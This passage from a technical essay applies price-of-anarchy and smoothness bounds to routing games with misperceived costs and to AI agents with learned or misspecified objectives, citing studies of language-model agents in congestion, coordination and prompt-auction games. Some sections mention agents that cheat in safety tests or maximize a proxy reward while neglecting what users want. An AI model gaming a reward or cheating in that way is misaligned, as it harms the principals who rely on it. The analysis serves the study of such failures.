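If the drivers' origins differ as well, the harm can grow exponentially with the size of the network. For odd p, Kleer and Schäfer construct networks with 2p + 6 junctions and two groups of drivers, who misperceive only one road. The deviation ratio in these networks is at least 1 + δF_{p+1}, where F_{p+1} is term p + 1 of the Fibonacci sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, ..., in which each number is the sum of the two before it. With 100 junctions and δ = 0.02, the ratio is above 90 million, though the delays on some roads have to be just as extreme.

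Errors that belong to whole routes can also do far more damage than errors on roads. The proof for the Braess network drops the part of the trip that two routes share, which is possible only if that part has the same perceived cost on both. This is why Nikolova and Stier-Moses could extend their bounds to drivers who dislike the standard deviation of their travel time only on series-parallel and Braess networks, and left other networks open. For arbitrary errors of up to a share δ on whole routes, Kleer and Schäfer find that the worst ratio on the larger Braess networks with an even number n of junctions is

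(1+δ) / (1 − δ(n/2 − 1)),

and that there is no limit once δ reaches 1/(n/2 − 1).

### An error of 1 per cent

Suppose drivers misjudge the cost of every road by up to 1 per cent in either direction, in a network with 101 junctions and one unit of traffic from s to t. Dividing all perceived costs by 0.99 turns this into a one-sided error of δ = 1.01/0.99 − 1 = 0.0202. The network bound is 1 + 50 × 0.0202 = 2.01, so the error could raise the social cost by 101 per cent. But if delays are affine, the one-sided smoothness bound limits the social cost to 1.35 times the optimum in a network of any size.

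Both bounds are correct because they make different assumptions about the delays. The network that attains 2.01 needs roads on which 2 per cent more traffic raises the delay from zero to almost an hour. An affine cost with nonnegative coefficients rises by at most 2 per cent when its load rises by 2 per cent. For the steep roads, smoothness would give a bound no better than 51.

The two bounds also use different baselines. The smoothness bound compares the outcome with the optimum, so it stays at 4/3 even when the error is zero and can't show that tiny errors are harmless. The network bound compares the outcome with the undistorted equilibrium and approaches 1 as the error vanishes, but it doesn't measure how inefficient that equilibrium is.

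When delays are affine, there is also a good bound on the harm of the error alone. *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?* (Cheng and Jiang, 2026) studies approximate equilibria, which include every equilibrium with a one-sided error of δ. For polynomial costs of degree d and small δ, the social cost differs from that of the exact equilibrium by a fraction of at most about √(dδ), or √δ for affine delays, regardless of the network's size or number of origins.

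With affine costs ax + b, we can derive such a limit in a few lines. Let x be the loads in the distorted equilibrium and z those in the undistorted one. Define, with sums over all roads,

S = Σ c(z)(x−z) and D = Σ a(x−z)².

S is at least zero because z is an equilibrium of the true game. Distorted drivers satisfy C(x) ≤ (1+δ) Σ c(x)z, which rearranges to

S + D ≤ [δ/(1+δ)] C(x).

The increase in social cost is

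C(x) − C(z) = S + Σ a(x−z)x ≤ S + √(D · C(x)),

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For δ up to 1/3, the right side is largest when S = 0, and the deviation ratio is therefore at most

1 / (1 − √(δ/(1+δ))).

For errors of 1 per cent this is 1.16. The calculation uses only total costs, so it also covers errors on whole routes. Without a restriction on delays, such errors could multiply the social cost by 101 in a Braess-type network with 100 junctions, and the increase would have no limit with 102 junctions.

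| Known about the network, with errors of 1% on each road | Limit relative to the undistorted equilibrium | Limit relative to the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Series-parallel, one origin and destination, any delays | 1.02 | none |
| 101 junctions, one origin and destination, any delays | 2.01 | none |
| Any network, affine delays | 1.16 | 1.35 |

In affine networks, selfishness can raise the total cost by a factor of at most 4/3 (the price of anarchy), and a 1 per cent error by at most 1.16. The product of these factors is 1.55, but the actual limit is 1.35, so no affine network can have both worst cases at once.

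Small departures from equilibrium can help as much as they harm. Cheng and Jiang place ten copies of Pigou's two roads in a row. Selfish drivers take the variable road every time and need ten hours. If a different tenth of the drivers takes the fixed road at each place, everyone needs 9.1 hours. The fastest route, which uses only variable roads, then takes nine hours. A navigation app could therefore save everyone 9 per cent of their time if drivers accepted routes about 1 per cent slower than the fastest.

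In any one network, a small enough error does little harm. *A sensitivity analysis for the price of anarchy in non-atomic congestion games* (2020) proves that the social cost of equilibrium changes continuously with the cost functions and the amount of traffic. How small the error must be depends on the network, and the steep Braess-type networks show that no single threshold works for every network without limits on size or delays.

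### Finding the worst distortion in a given network

Computing the worst distortion directly, instead of relying on the general bounds, is NP-hard even when the network and delay functions are known. Kleer and Schäfer prove this by linking it to the well-known hard problem of finding a route from s to t that visits every junction exactly once.

Suppose a network has n junctions, each road costs x when it carries x units of traffic, and one unit of traffic travels from s to t. The perceived cost of each road may exceed its true cost by up to n−1. If a route from s to t visits every junction once, adding n−1 to the perceived cost of every other road keeps all the drivers on that route. It has n−1 roads, each costing 1, so the social cost is n−1. No other traffic pattern costs as much, because a shorter route has fewer roads and splitting the traffic lowers the load on some roads. An efficient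 method for finding the worst distortion would therefore reveal whether such a route exists. This proof uses misperceptions far larger than the true costs, so it does not settle how hard the problem is when drivers misjudge costs by a few per cent.

Testing whether distortion can produce one particular traffic pattern is much easier. For drivers with a common origin, Kleer and Schäfer build a second network. Each road keeps its direction and gets the highest perceived cost allowed at its load. Each road in use also gets a reversed copy, whose cost is minus the lowest perceived cost allowed. Some permitted distortion produces the pattern if and only if no loop in this second network has a negative total cost, which standard shortest-path algorithms can check quickly. An analyst worried about a particular traffic jam can therefore find out whether errors of a given size could cause it, even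 when finding the worst possible jam is impractical.

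## Applying the bounds to AI agents with misspecified or learned objectives

All the bounds so far assume that the size or form of the error is known. When software agents act on an objective that someone specified badly or that training inferred from data, most of the work is finding out what the error is.

### Principals, agents and their two games

Suppose several people, the principals, each hand a task to a software agent, such as routing a van or buying computing time, and the agents compete for the same roads or servers. The true cost C is the sum of the costs the principals want to keep low, measured in minutes or money. The perceived cost Ĉ_i is whatever agent i's choices minimize, which may be a hand-written cost function, a learned cost model or a reward with its sign reversed. If the true and perceived costs satisfy generalized smoothness with constants (λ, μ), and the agents'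 play is an equilibrium of the perceived game, the principals' total true cost is at most λ/(1−μ) times the lowest possible total.

The theorems of Meir and Parkes concern any two sets of costs, so they hold whatever the source of the distortion. Chandan and colleagues also cover deliberate distortion, in teams of machines whose objectives a designer chooses. Neither paper considers objectives that a machine has learned or that a designer got wrong, and nobody seems to have published a test of biased smoothness on agents with such objectives. The theorems still apply to these agents if they meet the assumptions, but it is only an inference that a particular group does, and each assumption can fail.

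Choosing Ĉ_i requires care because an agent trained on a reward may not pursue that reward in new situations. An analyst can define Ĉ_i by the agent's behavior, which is hard to observe in full, or use the reward model as Ĉ_i and count every departure from it as regret, which then appears in the bound.

### An error that the data never show

If a learned cost model is within 10 per cent of the true cost on every road, including roads that no agent takes, the earlier bound of 1.54 for affine costs applies to the agents that use it.

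Two links run from s to t, with true costs of 1 hour and 0.2x hours, where x is the fraction of agents using the second link. The agents share a model that has the correct cost for the fixed link but overestimates the variable link's cost as 1.1 + 0.2x, perhaps because its training data date from a period of roadworks. All the agents therefore use the fixed link, and every trip takes an hour, exactly as the model predicts. If they all used the variable link instead, each trip would take 0.2 hours, so the true cost is five times the optimum. Selfish agents with a correct model would reach that optimum on their own, so none of the loss comes from selfishness.

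The model makes no error on any trip that the fleet records, so retraining on those records would not change it. The biased smoothness bound does reflect the problem. With an equilibrium load of 0 and an optimal load of 1, the condition on the variable link is 1.1 ≤ 0.2λ, so λ must be at least 5.5, and the bound is 5.5. However, an analyst can find this out only by knowing the true cost of a link that nobody uses. And since the true cost of the empty link is zero, the ratio ĉ/c is infinite there, so no constants work for all loads.

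An average over test data can hide the error almost completely. Suppose engineers send one trip in a thousand over the variable link. The model is wrong by about 1.1 hours on that trip and correct on the other 999, so the average error is about four seconds per trip. A test score weights outcomes by how often they occur in the data, but the smoothness proof also depends on the costs of switches the agents decline to make.

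However, the proof uses only the outcomes that occur and each agent's switch to its part of the optimum, as with additive errors in finite games. A practical test could therefore send single agents over alternatives they normally avoid and compare the predicted cost with the real one. Nobody knows the optimum in advance, so the trials have to cover every alternative that might belong to it. In the two-link example, one trial would expose the error and save the agent almost an hour.

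Economists have studied such situations under two names. One is self-confirming equilibrium, which Fudenberg and Levine described in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (1993). Each player responds optimally to beliefs that agree with everything he observes, but he may be wrong about what would happen if he acted differently. The two-link example is a self-confirming equilibrium, and a little exploration ends it.

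Exploration may not help in a Berk–Nash equilibrium, which Esponda and Pouzo introduced in *Berk–Nash Equilibrium* (2016). In this equilibrium, a player considers only a limited family of models, which may not include the truth, and settles on those that best fit the data his own behaviour helps to generate. Suppose the agents assume that the variable link always takes 10 per cent longer than the fixed one, and learn only how slow both are overall. If 1 per cent of trips use the variable link, the best fit by least squares puts the fixed link at 0.99 hours and the variable link at 1.09. The agents still prefer the fixed link, and more data will not change that. The engineers do get a warning in this case, though, because trips predicted to take 1.09 hours take a few seconds.

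Biased smoothness takes the distorted cost ĉ as given and bounds the welfare loss it causes. These equilibrium concepts help explain which wrong ĉ can persist when agents learn from data.

### Copies of one model

The road-by-road proof requires a uniform population. Copies of one model may not be uniform, because they share only their weights. What they pursue also depends on their prompts, histories and principals, which can differ.

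Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, measured how far copies of the same model can diverge. In one game, two Gemini Pro agents each choose how much to produce, and higher total output lowers the profit on every unit. In equilibrium each produces 5 and earns 25, but if each produced 3.75, each would earn about 28. From every choice, they calculated the weight β on the other agent's profit that would make that choice optimal. Both agents began at β = 0. In round 2, one agent cut its output to 4, which corresponds to β = 0.4, while the other stayed at 0. By round 5 both had reached β = 1 and the joint optimum. Near the end of the game, β fell to 0.6 and then to 0. When the experimenters made one agent's opponent raise its output, the agent's β dropped to 0 at once, then recovered after the opponent lowered its output again.

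So two copies of one model, playing the same game in the same round, can form a mixed population. The fitted β is also not a stable preference, since an agent may give way now only because it expects to gain later. Behavior also depended on the prompt. Agents told to maximize only the current round's payoff converged to the selfish equilibrium, while one of the prompts that led to cooperation included an explanation of its benefits and advice to signal it.

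Bounds that assume one fixed β would no longer apply under such drift, but some bounds would still hold. In affine congestion games, for example, the limit of 3 holds for any mixture of altruism levels between 0 and 1, so it would hold in each round if the agents played an equilibrium of that round's perceived game.

Copies that do perceive identical costs can still do badly, because in a congestion game they often need to choose differently from one another. Ten agents that choose at random among ten identical servers are in the same position as the ten players on identical roads earlier, and their expected total cost is 1.9 times the optimum. If the same reasoning leads all ten to one server, the total is ten times the optimum, even though the agents perceive their costs correctly in both cases. The usual limit of 2.5 doesn't apply when all ten share a server, since any agent could lower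 its cost from 10 to 1 by moving, so the outcome isn't an equilibrium.

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models on problems of this kind in about 53,000 one-shot games. Each agent knew that the others ran the same model, but the agents could not communicate. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for the worst symmetric equilibrium. In two-player games that reward matching choices, most models scored above 0. In games that reward different choices, several open-weight models scored below −0.5. Two stronger hosted models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the equilibrium in nearly all the two-player games.

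The study also included congestion games between two teams of two or three agents, but only the eleven open-weight models played them. With two options, two models scored about 0.5 and eight scored below 0. With three options, even the top two scored slightly below 0. The hosted models might have done better, but the researchers left them out because of the cost.

Using a variety of models is not a safe remedy. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) finds that when a shared resource is scarce, mixing models and using reinforcement learning each make overload more frequent. Giving every copy its own source of random numbers is simpler and would bring the ten agents on ten servers back to 1.9.

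### Whether language-model agents have low regret

For agents that never settle into an equilibrium, the bound requires each agent's average regret, measured in perceived cost, to fall towards zero. Goodyear, Guo and Johari tested this condition in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025), using 18 copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The agents chose routes for 40 rounds, repeating an experiment that Rapoport and colleagues had run with people.

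One of the two networks is a Braess network. Each outer route costs 210 points plus 10 for every agent on its variable road. A free link creates another route that uses both variable roads and avoids the fixed 210 points. This route costs an agent at least 30 points less whatever the others do, so in equilibrium all 18 agents take it, at a cost of 360 points each. The average cost at the optimum is about 298 points, so the ratio of equilibrium to optimal cost is 1.21.

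The researchers varied only how the prompt described earlier rounds:

| Players | Average number on the link route, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a full transcript, payoffs and everyone's choices | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o with a summary, payoffs and everyone's choices | 10.9 |
| GPT-4o with a summary, its own regret and its own choices | 17.7 |
| People | 14.8 |
| Multiplicative weights, a standard no-regret algorithm | 13.9 |
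| Equilibrium | 18 |

Goodyear and colleagues measure regret against the best choice in each round, whereas the theorem uses regret against one fixed action over all rounds. The two measures agree in the Braess network because the link route is best in every round. They can differ in the other network, which has only the two outer routes, but Goodyear and colleagues' measure is never lower than the theorem's.

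In the network with two routes, an even split gives every agent a cost of 300. When agents received full transcripts, only about 15 per cent of them took the emptier route. A split of 15 to 3 gives an average cost of 340, which is 13 per cent above the optimum. Giving agents summaries instead cut the measured regret by a factor of four or five. The same model can therefore meet or fail the theorem's requirement depending on the format of its prompt, and newer models need to be tested separately.

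Reducing regret can raise the total cost, although the theorem limits how bad low-regret play can get. In the Braess network, agents with summaries came closer to equilibrium than agents with full transcripts and generally earned less, because the equilibrium there is worse than a disorganized mixture of routes. Piliouras and colleagues also construct no-regret learners that would pass an audit that checked only regret, yet end up playing only strictly dominated actions, meaning actions that are worse than some alternative whatever the others do.

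AI agents could be trained directly for low regret. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) shows that when training minimizes regret, one stationary point is smoothed fictitious play, a known learning rule whose regret vanishes. However, training may not end at that point, and the result covers only a single-layer model.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that agents that update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and learn to respond optimally eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game. But such an equilibrium can rest on threats. For example, an agent may stay on a slow road every day because the others would punish it for leaving, which leaves it with high regret in each day's game. Single-round smoothness bounds don't cover this case, and the outcome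 may be better or worse than they allow.

High failure rates do not necessarily mean that agents reason badly. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had three or four language-model agents decide in each round whether to use a resource with room for one or two. Larger models overloaded it 72.5 per cent of the time and smaller ones 53.8 per cent, although the runs also differed in other ways. Mori and Johnson compare this with agents that decide at random, with a probability set so that average demand equals capacity. Such agents would overload the resource 25.9 per cent of the time with three agents and one place, and 31.25 per cent with four agents and two places.

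However, an agent scored a point for drawing when there was room and for abstaining when there was an overload, so the payoffs did not reward matching capacity. With three agents and one place, each agent draws half the time in the symmetric equilibrium, which causes an overload in 50 per cent of rounds. With four agents and two places, the equilibrium overload rate is 57 per cent. Selfish players with correct perceptions would produce about the same rate as the smaller models, so at most the larger models' excess needs to be explained by distortion or synchronized choices.

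### Delegation games

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, study almost the same pair of games without using smoothness. Each principal has one agent, the agents play a game with their own payoffs, and the principals' payoffs depend on what the agents do. Four measures describe the situation:

- **Individual alignment** compares an agent's payoffs with its principal's, after shifting and rescaling both to a common centre and size. It is 1 minus half the distance between them, so identical preferences give 1 and opposite ones give 0.
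- **Individual capability** is the share of the attainable range of its own payoff that an agent secures, given what the others do.
- **Collective alignment** describes how similar the agents' payoffs are to one another.
- **Collective capability** describes how much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best joint outcome the agents manage to close.

Their main theorem limits the principals' welfare loss, the difference between the best possible average payoff and the actual one. The limit is a sum. It has one term for misaligned agents, one for agents that respond poorly, one for agents that fail to cooperate, and a remainder that vanishes if all the agents' payoffs are on the same scale relative to their principals'. With n principals, the term for misalignment is

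(4K/n) Σ m_i(1 − A_i),

where A_i is the alignment of agent i and m_i the size of its principal's payoffs. The number K converts an average error into a worst-case one. By the definition of alignment, the average distance between the rescaled payoffs is 2(1−A_i). At any single outcome the gap may be K times as large, and a comparison between two outcomes can include two such gaps, which gives the 4K.

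The strength of the bound depends on K, even with a single agent. Suppose an agent can choose among 100 routes, of which one takes 0.2 hours, one takes an hour, and the rest are spread evenly between 1 and 10 hours. It estimates every time correctly except the shortest, which it puts at 1.1 hours, so it takes the one-hour route. Its alignment is 0.98, although its trip takes five times as long as the fastest one. If we measure average distance by the root mean square, K is the square root of the number of routes, here 10, and the theorem limits the loss to about 1.8 hours. The actual loss is 0.8 hours. With 10,000 routes and the same single error, alignment rises to 0.998 and K to 100, and the limit stays at about 1.8 hours, which is twice the largest error, as in the additive bound for finite games.

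A high alignment score is therefore not very informative by itself when there are many outcomes. In numerical tests, Sourbut and colleagues likewise found that their bounds were looser in larger games. They also found alignment much easier to estimate from sampled outcomes than capability, which requires observing agents act both alone and together. But the sample has to include outcomes that the agents avoid. In the two-link example, no one could detect the misalignment from records of the agents' own trips.

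The delegation theorem covers any finite game and accounts for the benefit of agents communicating or making commitments to each other, but it needs the welfare of the worst equilibrium as an input. Sourbut and colleagues show that a game can lose almost all its welfare in its only equilibrium, even when the agents are perfectly aligned and individually capable. Collective capability doesn't predict how much of that loss the agents will avoid, because it is defined using the welfare they achieve. Smoothness can bound the worst equilibrium in games with more structure. In affine congestion games, for example, the total cost at equilibrium is at most 2.5 times the optimum. Because smoothness bounds a ratio rather than a difference, it suits costs that vary widely in scale but is less useful when the optimum is close to zero.

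Both theories have trouble when agents use different scales. Suppose one agent's payoffs are ten times its principal's, while another's match its principal's. Option X is worth 1 to the first principal and 0 to the second, and option Y is worth 0 to the first and 5 to the second. If the agents cooperate perfectly to maximize the sum of their own payoffs, they choose X, which gives them a total of 10 instead of 5 but gives the principals 1 instead of 5. This happens even though each agent has exactly its principal's preferences. Player weights repair a smoothness bound in a similar situation, but these agents choose X however the game is analyzed.

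### Auctions for prompts

*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) applies the price of anarchy to a market in which AI agents bid to answer each user's prompt. The highest bidder pays its bid and collects a reward that depends on the quality of its answer. An agent's value for a prompt is the reward it expects minus the cost of computing the answer. Agents bid less than their value to make a profit, so a prompt may not go to the best agent for it.

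In this literature the ratio is welfare divided by the optimum, so higher is better. Every equilibrium achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the optimum, about 63 per cent, and at least 1 − 1/e², about 86.5 per cent, if the agents' values are independent. Trivedi and colleagues show that competition improves the general guarantee. If at least two agents always value the prompt at a share α or more of the average best value, the guarantee is

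(1 − 1/e) + α/e,

or 82 per cent for α = 0.5. If the rivals reach 90 per cent of the average best value only nine times out of ten, the guarantee stays at 63 per cent with two such agents, but it is 74 per cent with four and 84 per cent with sixteen.

These results assume that agents estimate their own values correctly on average. If they don't, the theorem still holds, but for welfare measured by the estimates. Suppose every estimate is at most A times the true value and at least 1/B of it. The winner's true value is at least its estimate divided by A, and the best estimate is at least the best true value divided by B, so the guarantee shrinks by a factor of AB. With errors of up to 10 per cent in either direction, the guarantee falls from 63 per cent to 52 per cent. Stronger competition can remove the loss from low bids, but with these errors this argument can't guarantee more than 82 per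 cent, because an agent that overestimates its value can outbid one whose true value is higher.

The reward itself can also be wrong. It might come from a user's rating, a set of software tests or another model that grades the answer, and agents that maximize this reward may neglect what the user wanted. Trivedi and colleagues treat the reward as the user's value, so their guarantee doesn't account for any difference between the two.

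### One agent that does not learn

Some learning rules guarantee more than a bounded ratio. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (Shah and Marden, 2026) examines a rule that leads agents to the best joint outcome in the long run, although each agent sees only its own actions and payoffs. The guarantee holds if all the agents follow the rule and the game is one in which every group of players can affect someone outside the group.

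They then let one agent deviate. In one example, three players each choose A or B, and the best outcome has a total payoff of 1. Player 3 gets stuck on B, which is its correct action. But while player 3 plays B, player 1's payoff no longer depends on player 2. Player 1 receives 0 from A and 0.1 from B, so it learns to play B, although player 2 needs it to play A. The total falls to 0.2.

A better learning rule couldn't prevent this. Shah and Marden construct another game in which player 1 sees the same payoffs but B is the right choice. No rule that uses only an agent's own experience can be right in both games. A self-interested deviant can also keep the same rule and change one parameter to make the whole group maximize a total in which the deviant's payoff counts, for example, ten times as much as anyone else's.

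The smoothness guarantee starts out weaker, but it loosens only gradually as players' regret grows. In an affine congestion game with low-regret players, the average total cost is at most 2.5 times the optimum plus 1.5 times the players' total regret. If one agent gets stuck and has a regret of ten minutes per round, this bound rises by 15 minutes, regardless of the number of other agents. The bound assumes that the others keep their regret low in response. With a continuum of drivers, a small misled minority can do much more harm, but only when delays rise steeply with traffic and the network is not series-parallel.

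### How often agents misbehave and what it costs

A safety test may report only how often an agent misbehaves. Suppose in a fixed set of test scenarios, one agent cheats in 1 per cent of runs and another in 5 per cent.

Neither figure can replace A, B or δ in a bound, because a frequency doesn't measure how much each incident adds to the cost. Suppose both agents achieve the optimal cost in their honest runs. If one agent cheats in 1 per cent of runs and incurs 100 times the optimal cost each time, its average cost is 1.99 times the optimum. If the other cheats in 5 per cent of runs but only doubles the cost, its average is 1.05 times the optimum. The rates also describe agents in a fixed set of scenarios, while the price of anarchy depends on how agents respond to one another.

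### What a worst case is good for

Even a valid bound may be a poor forecast. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, prove that in the games that attain the price of anarchy, every agent is indifferent between its equilibrium action and its action in the optimum, so a small perturbation could move agents away from that equilibrium.

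They measure how firmly agents prefer their equilibrium actions by the stability margin S. It is the total extra cost that agents would perceive if each in turn switched alone to its optimal action, divided by the social cost. The smoothness proof normally uses only the fact that this extra cost isn't negative. If we keep it, the proof gives a ratio of at most

λ / (1 − μ + S).

For affine congestion games without distortion, the limit on inefficiency falls from 2.5 at S = 0 to 2.17 at S = 0.1 and 1.43 at S = 0.5, so agents that are firmly attached to their choices can't be very inefficient. Hill and colleagues compute limits with a linear program that also covers tolls, and for some classes of games their limits are strictly better than earlier ones.

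This weakens the case for reading a bound as a prediction only slightly, because even a tiny margin allows a ratio close to the worst case. In the earlier game with three altruists, a small change in the roads made all of them strictly prefer the bad equilibrium, and the ratio fell only from 3 to 2.97. The margin is also of little practical use, since computing it requires the optimal allocation, and anyone who has that can calculate the ratio directly.

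The auction simulations support the objection more strongly. Trivedi and colleagues simulated strategic bidders on a large set of prompts and model answers, and the losses were often much smaller than the worst case of 37 per cent. They responded by proving better bounds for markets with close competitors. These bounds are still guarantees, but they leave out cases that cannot occur in such markets. The same approach would suit other AI agents whose designers know something about the network or the form of the error.

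Learned objectives give a further reason not to rely on average error. An agent that minimizes a learned cost tends to choose options whose cost its model underestimates. Suppose 100 routes all take an hour, and the model's errors are independent and spread evenly over plus or minus 10 per cent. The errors average 5 per cent in size, but the lowest predicted time is expected to be 0.902 hours, an error of almost 10 per cent. The agent may take that route even if a fixed toll or another known charge makes it worse than the rest. The errors that affect the outcome are therefore close to the model's worst, even when nobody is trying to exploit them.
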